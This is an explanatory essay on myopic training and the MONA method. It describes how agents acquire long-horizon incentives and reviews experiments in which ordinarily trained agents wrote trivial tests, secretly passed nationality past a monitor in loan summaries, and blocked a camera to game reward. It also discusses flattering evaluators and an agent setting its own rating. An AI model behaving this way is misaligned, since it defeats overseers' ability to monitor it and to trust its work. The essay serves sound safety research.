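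The evaluator could ask forecasters in the market a better question, such as how an independent auditor with full access to the records will judge the work in five years. This helps only if the groundwork would not also mislead the auditor. A forecaster with a stake in the answer might also try to influence the result, so the evaluator would have to supervise the forecasters as well as the agent.

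Ngo thought that even a supervisor's forecasts could be compromised. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. An accurate enough prediction contains the propaganda, which persuades the supervisor to rate the opening more highly, so the agent gets credit for propaganda it hasn't yet written.

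Ngo argued that if the supervisor's forecast were too vague to be persuasive, it would also be too vague for difficult tasks. A supervisor who wants a rocket has to see why the agent is making a particular bolt months before it is needed, and Ngo thought engineering depends on exact details even more than persuasion does.

The rocket argument seems too strong. Engineers can approve parts by checking them against a design and established tests, without picturing the whole construction. A novel has no such test, so a supervisor who wants to know whether readers will like the ending has to imagine reading it. Ngo's worry is therefore most serious for work whose value depends on how people react to it, such as fiction, advertising and political advice.

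The agent can also influence a forecast directly, by making its action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues analyze this with a causal diagram. They say an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. They prove that an ordinary far-sighted agent has an incentive to control all current and future states and rewards, while their one-step agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The one-step agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a future deception, but it still has an incentive to make the evaluator believe now that its action will turn out well.

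### Retraining on long-term results

A system can acquire a long horizon even if every training step maximizes a single number. Carroll and colleagues explain how this happens in recommender systems, which choose videos or articles for users. In 2016 YouTube's system chose videos partly by how much longer it expected the user to watch in that session. It planned only one step ahead, picking the video with the highest prediction. But session length also depends on what the system recommends next.

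Such a system typically goes through the same cycle many times:

1. It recommends whatever its current model predicts will have the best long-term result.
2. The company records what actually happened.
3. The company retrains the model on those records, and the cycle starts again.

This is policy iteration, which extended an agent's foresight from 41 steps to 100 in the setup example. Here it uses records of results instead of a person's ratings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system's effective horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon in the measurements it is trained on.

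Suppose a company trains an agent to choose the action with the highest predicted total reward over the next 30 days. Ordinary work earns 1/2 per day. Gaining influence takes ten days that earn nothing, after which the agent earns 1 per day, and its progress is never lost. At first the agent does ordinary work and only occasionally spends a day on influence by chance. Eventually it has spent nine days on influence and, by chance, spends a tenth. The recorded 30-day reward for that last step is 29, compared with 15 for ordinary work, so after retraining the agent takes the step whenever it can. After the next round of retraining, it also takes the second-to-last step, which leads to a total of 28. If its predictions are accurate and chance steps supply enough data, the agent starts gaining influence from scratch after ten rounds.

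This agent picks the highest of several predicted numbers, each of which comes from honest measurement, and never compares plans. Yet it accepts any setup of up to 14 days, just as an agent with a 30-day moving window does.

Even short measurements can bring back long-horizon incentives if the rating includes the model's own predictions. Suppose the rating for an action is today's reward plus 0.99 times the highest rating the model predicts for any action tomorrow. This is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it leads to the same long-run behaviour as planning with γ = 0.99. The company measures only one day at a time, but the agent's effective horizon is 459 days. Demski used Q-learning to argue that the label "one-step" can mislead, because training a system to imitate a far-sighted Q-learner one step at a time is not significantly different from training a far-sighted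 Q-learner.

Carroll and colleagues caution that long-term results are hard to predict, that users change for other reasons, and that companies filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. Nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice. A longer horizon can also make a system behave better. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead may recommend it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a system that looks further ahead may also learn to encourage addiction because doing so increases its reward.

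Long-term incentives can also enter through the way designers choose between systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learning method gives the system no tendency to adopt it. They tested whether such incentives stay hidden in a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, so an agent with a one-step horizon should defect. But defecting also lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

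Krueger and colleagues then trained whole populations of simple one-step learners, regularly replacing the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Cooperators had higher scores at selection time, so they were copied more often. Designers do something similar when they try several versions of a system and keep the one with the best yearly results. However, *Non-myopia stories* (2023), an essay on how systems acquire long-term goals, says it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

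Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning with γ = 0 can fail even without selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation followed by a reward of 0 and defection followed by −1/2, so cooperation can look just as good as defection. A universal agent would not make this mistake for long, because it remembers its last move and can learn that defecting yields 1/2 more whichever move came before.

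To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. This largely restored one-step behaviour in the game but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

A universal agent with a fixed objective does not go through retraining or selection, but its human evaluator can have the same effect. Suppose the evaluator records how earlier actions turned out and uses the records to rate new ones. The first time the agent lays the groundwork for deceiving the evaluator, perhaps by accident, the evaluator rates the action 0.4. Months later the records show an excellent result, so the evaluator rates the next attempt 0.9. The agent still looks only one step ahead, but its ratings now reflect the long-term value of deceiving the evaluator.

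### One-step training and one-step reasoning

Ngo, Shah and Demski all agreed that training a system on one-step ratings doesn't guarantee that it reasons only one step ahead. If the ratings depend on long-term consequences, a system that thinks about those consequences will predict the ratings better, and training will reinforce that thinking.

*Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that adds features to a company's software. A programmer rates each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. During training, the AI learns to simulate the release of a feature and count the resulting users, because this predicts the programmer's guesses well. The resulting system chooses features for their effect on long-term growth, and it may go on pursuing growth when nobody is rating it. The essay also suggests that training may be more likely to produce long-term goals because they are simpler.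 For example, "collect as many stamps as possible by midnight" adds a deadline to the simpler goal "collect as many stamps as possible".

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, accepted Demski's point about Q-learning but thought the inner workings of the trained system still mattered. A system trying to imitate a far-sighted agent would copy even that agent's odd habits, while one that had adopted the agent's goal would drop any habit that got in the way. The two might behave alike throughout training and differ afterwards. Nobody in the discussion had a reliable way to train a system that imitates the agent without adopting its goal.

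This problem does not arise for a universal agent, because its objective is part of its definition. A trained system's goals may differ from the rewards it received in training. The one-step version of AIXI looks further ahead only to predict its next rating. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* makes the same distinction, arguing that a system does optimize its reward when it works mainly by explicitly searching for reward, as AIXI does.

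*Open Problems with Myopia* describes another way a short-sighted agent can behave as if it were far-sighted. Pressing a button increases reward by 1 in the current episode and reduces reward by 10 in the next. An agent might reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it doesn't press the button, its predecessor probably didn't either. It then expects to be better off by 9 if it doesn't press. AIXI does not reason this way, at least when its history shows what happened in the previous episode. It treats that history as fixed and its own action as a free choice, so it presses the button.

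### What keeps the incentive out

Groundwork is never worthwhile for a one-step universal agent if the evaluator fixes each rating before any consequences appear and the agent cannot influence the forecast behind that rating. The evaluator may still reward long projects, including some that gather resources, but only for reasons it already has. Under these conditions, the groundwork in the example stays at 0.4 however valuable the later deception would be.

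The timing condition is fairly easy to enforce for a single action. An evaluator can lock in a rating before the action takes effect. It is harder to enforce over years, because evaluators learn from experience. If they learn from the agent's own successes, they have to check that those successes are real.

The condition on forecasts cannot hold completely. As *Open Problems with Myopia* points out, a person has to learn something about an action to approve of it, and whatever they learn affects their state of mind. Telling the evaluator less reduces the agent's influence but also makes the forecast worse. For example, an evaluator who hears only that a novel is 300 pages long cannot be swayed by its propaganda, but also cannot judge its quality.

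The agent still has an incentive to persuade the evaluator at each step. It doesn't do so to raise later ratings, but the effects can still accumulate. Suppose a little flattery raises each day's rating and also leaves the evaluator slightly more trusting, so that the rating for groundwork rises by 0.01 a day. After 21 days that rating has risen from 0.4 to 0.61, and the agent switches from honest work to groundwork. The agent never planned this, and a check on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Using a different evaluator each day could prevent the build-up, much as Krueger and colleagues moved learners between environments, provided that the evaluators don't influence one another.

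Approved work can also make a harmful action possible in a single step. An agent might become the administrator of a company's computers through 300 days of useful work, with each day's rating fixed in advance and fully deserved. On day 301, one command would let it set its own rating to 1. It now has a strong incentive to type that command, even though it had none to work towards gaining the access. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps well below the size at which one could do unacceptable damage. The designer has to reconsider that size whenever the agent gains new access, because the same command was harmless on the first day.

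## Experiments with one-step training and far-sighted approval

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines a one-step horizon with human or automated estimates of long-run value. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on two language-model tasks and in a small gridworld. In all three settings, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit a flaw in their reward over several steps, while agents trained with MONA did not, even though both received the same feedback.

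### The training objective

In state s_t, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent picks the action a_t that maximizes

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …]

where the sum continues to the end of the episode. A MONA agent maximizes

r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval.

MONA changes the training procedure only slightly. The trainers record episodes as usual, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already there, and run the standard update. Suppose an episode's two steps earn rewards of 0.3 and 0.9. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first action with 1.2, while MONA credits it with 0.3. If the first action led to the 0.9 by corrupting the second evaluation, only ordinary training reinforces it for doing so.

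The approval can come from a fixed rule, a person or another model, as long as it doesn't depend on the action's actual results. The overseer also must not look up those results in a highly accurate simulator. In a January 2025 forum post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but the team later ruled out using them as such a simulator. The overseer should give credit only for consequences that a trusted person can imagine and understand. In the comments on that post, Shah allowed one kind of real feedback. When an agent operates a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of each action, which helps to avoid simple mistakes.

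### Test-driven programming

In the first task, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, receives a programming problem in plain language. It writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, then writes the program. A fixed copy of the model provides the approval by rating whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The reward for the program is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

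The agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but so easy that a wrong program passes them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get the top rating, which is worth 0.1. With thorough tests, a program of 200 characters passes seven out of ten and earns 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With trivial tests, a wrong program of 50 characters passes all ten and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.4 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, while MONA credits it with 0.1 in both.

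Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems, with ten runs for each method, and checked their programs against separate, high-quality tests. The ordinary agents earned more of the reward they were trained on but did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, they were writing trivial tests and incorrect programs that matched those tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no final percentages. Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agents never came across it.

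As the calculation shows, MONA doesn't reward thorough tests either. It only removes the reason to prefer trivial ones, so the outcome depends partly on the tests the starting model tended to write, which were usually correct but somewhat narrow.

Gemini was already good at the programming problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced the exploit, but the agent learned nothing new with MONA. Some of the MONA agents' improvement in programming was therefore probably ability the model already had.

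MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In some runs, the agent wrote a program that handled each known test as a special case instead of solving the problem. Such programs are long, so the penalty on length removed the incentive to write them.

### Loan review

In the second task, the same model reviews invented loan applications and is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. It first writes a summary of the application, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on that summary. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, reads the summary and subtracts up to 1 for any mention of nationality.

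Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, but comparing income with expenses predicts it only 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that secretly passes the nationality on to its second step can average 1.

Over five runs per method, the ordinary agents scored close to the maximum. The MONA agents reached about 0.4, the best possible score without using nationality. The monitor almost never penalized either kind of agent, with average penalties below 0.002. To test whether the decisions depended on nationality, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would fall from 1 to −1 in this test. The ordinary agents' scores dropped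 sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

A further check suggests that the exploit involved both steps. The researchers gave the ordinary agents' summaries to a fixed copy of the original model and let it decide. Early in training, this copy did nearly as well as the agents. Later the agents did better than the copy, so they had learned to write summaries that they could read better than it could.

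In a version of the same task where approval depended on outcomes, the fixed copy made a decision from each summary, and the summary received the reward for that decision. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality, even though it was optimizing only one step. It had learned to influence the copy, so it didn't need to coordinate with its own later step.

These two tasks provide more evidence about one-step training than about far-sighted approval. The monitor does not reward a useful summary, nor does the test rating reward good coverage. Farquhar and colleagues take the results as evidence that approval need not be perfect. But the episodes have only two steps, and the model could already write a reasonable summary or test, so the agents needed very little guidance about the future.

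### Camera Dropbox

The gridworld, called Camera Dropbox, depends much more on approval. An agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box there. The exploit is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended behaviour therefore earns slightly less than 1, while the exploit earns at least 1.5, so an agent that plans to the end of the episode always prefers the exploit.

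The researchers produced the approval by giving a separate planner a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for every box after the first. They computed the best policy for this reward and used its expected future reward as the approval. Each step spent blocking the camera lowers the approval slightly and gains nothing under the corrected reward, so a one-step agent goes straight for the hole.

Heath took the final rates for neural-network agents from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released.

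| Final behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that began by always using the exploit. The agent unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the exploit.

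However, this protection covers only the preparation, not the last move. By the published formula, a MONA agent that found the camera already blocked would also push in the second box, because that push earns 1 immediately. The agent is therefore safe only as long as nothing else blocks the camera, just as the administrator is safe only as long as nothing else brings it within one command of setting its own rating.

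### Noisier approval and longer horizons

Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's lookahead from 1 step to 50 and added random errors to the approval. With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and the exploit became more common as the lookahead grew. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer lookahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate lookahead gave good performance without the exploit.

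The grid's rewards explain why a one-step agent is so sensitive to errors. A move in the wrong direction usually reduces the total reward by only about 0.02, for one step to make it and another to undo it. One of the noise levels tested had a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times as large. A longer lookahead helps because the agent can then see the real reward of 1 for delivering a box.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer lookahead to do the task at all, but it showed less exploitation than it did with very noisy approval.

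Errors matter less when the agent can easily correct them. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah imagined an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, then approves going back and clicking on the booking page. The agent wastes two steps but still books the table.

A horizon can be both useful and safe only if the exploit takes longer than the intended task. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the further ahead it could safely look. A designer who doesn't know the shortest exploit can't calculate this limit and has to guess conservatively.

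The general formula for a longer lookahead adds up ordinary rewards and counts approval once, at the end, but the gridworld algorithm is described as adding approval to the reward at every step. This makes the horizon results harder to interpret. As in the errand example, adding up value estimates can give an agent a reason to delay, so some of the change may not come from the longer horizon. Repeated approval can't fully explain the exploit, since an agent with a 50-step lookahead prefers the exploit even without approval.

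A longer lookahead doesn't always bring more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. The short-sighted agent does better only because the first step that looks better to it happens to lead to the better future. Each step of a long exploit might also happen to look good, so they can't guarantee that a MONA agent never carries one out.

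### What the agents lost

MONA received less of the measured reward in all three settings. In loan review it averaged about 0.4 when nearly 1 was available, and in the gridworld it received less than 1 when the exploit yielded at least 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues consider this loss almost inevitable, because ordinary training maximizes total reward and MONA does not. A developer who sees only the measured reward will often think MONA produced the worse agent.

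In these tests, though, the reward lost under one-step training came from the exploits. None of the tasks contained a valuable long strategy that the overseer failed to foresee, such as AlphaGo's move 37. In the gridworld, the approval came from a policy already optimal for the intended task. The experiments therefore don't measure the main drawback of a short horizon, which is that the agent misses good plans that nobody would have approved in advance.

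The researchers also chose the tasks because ordinary training could learn an exploit in them. They tried another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. The ordinary agents sometimes tried to cooperate but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the longer episodes and having two learners made training too difficult. The experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents the exploit, because ordinary training didn't learn it.

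### Heath's tests of learned approval

In a 2026 study, Heath, an independent researcher, examined what happens when approval comes from an imperfect learned model instead of an exact calculation. Heath rebuilt the public Camera Dropbox code and added five interchangeable sources of approval: exact values, noisy values, deliberately wrong values, a learned classifier, and a learned classifier with calibrated probabilities.

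The learned versions use two simple statistical models. For each action, one estimates the probability that it belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the first estimate minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2 would get an approval of 0.5.

No agent with learned approval showed substantial exploitation. The best of them used a one-step horizon and a calibrated classifier trained on 512 examples. It never exploited, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for exact approval, so it mostly failed to do anything useful. Its average true return was −0.363, on a scale where an agent that never delivers a box gets −0.5 and a successful one gets nearly 1.

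Heath acknowledges that these agents may have avoided the exploit only because they had learned so little. The best one trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. If each step is one move in the grid, as is usual in such software, 1,536 steps is only about 31 full-length episodes. Longer training might make the agents competent, or it might bring the exploit back.

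The study is also limited because most settings had only one run, all the tests used one kind of gridworld, and language models helped write the code and run some of the experiments. Heath confirmed the original contrast between MONA and ordinary training from the released data, without repeating the full neural-network training.

The learned approval also relies on examples of the exploit, so somebody has to recognize it in advance, but MONA is meant to help when nobody can. Heath set out to study how far approval can depend on outcomes but did not test the riskiest methods, in which the overseer or the agent finishes the task in a simulation. The loan experiment with the fixed copy remains the more direct evidence on that question.

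### When the method is worth using

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is most valuable when developers can't fully trust either their measure of success or their ability to judge the agent's individual steps. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, MONA would only make the agent weaker. For 2025 systems, they recommended improving monitoring and correcting the reward whenever an exploit turned up.

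They make an exception for cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which lets resistant bacteria survive.

This exception matters more in recent systems. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, found attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 tasks it audited. Several took more than 30 steps, and the attempts used between 5 and 45 percent as much text as honest work on the same task. The benchmark's defences kept all of them from earning any reward, but the exploits took so little text that an agent training on such tasks would have good reason to keep looking for them.

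Developers still mostly rely on detection. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model with regular audits and giving zero reward to any attempt that the automated grader confirmed as an exploit. The share of attempts confirmed as exploits stayed below 2 percent throughout. This is encouraging for exploits the grader can recognize, but the figure can't include those it misses, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

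### From small experiments to universal agents

For a one-step universal agent, the main finding follows from the definition. The experiments provide evidence that a one-step objective also works on trained neural networks, whose behaviour the definition can't guarantee.

The gridworld planner is the closest to a universal agent, because it knows its environment and calculates the best plan exactly. But that environment has only 16 cells, and the researchers knew its exploit in advance. The language-model agents were much weaker planners, and needed hundreds of training steps to settle on exploits that the researchers had deliberately made easy to find.

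A universal agent searches more thoroughly, so it would also be more likely to find actions that the overseer overrates. Suppose the errors in the overseer's approval are independent and normally distributed. The largest error in the agent's favour then averages about one standard deviation when it chooses among four moves, and nearly five when it chooses among a million messages. An overseer accurate enough for the grid could therefore be far too unreliable for an agent that writes long messages.
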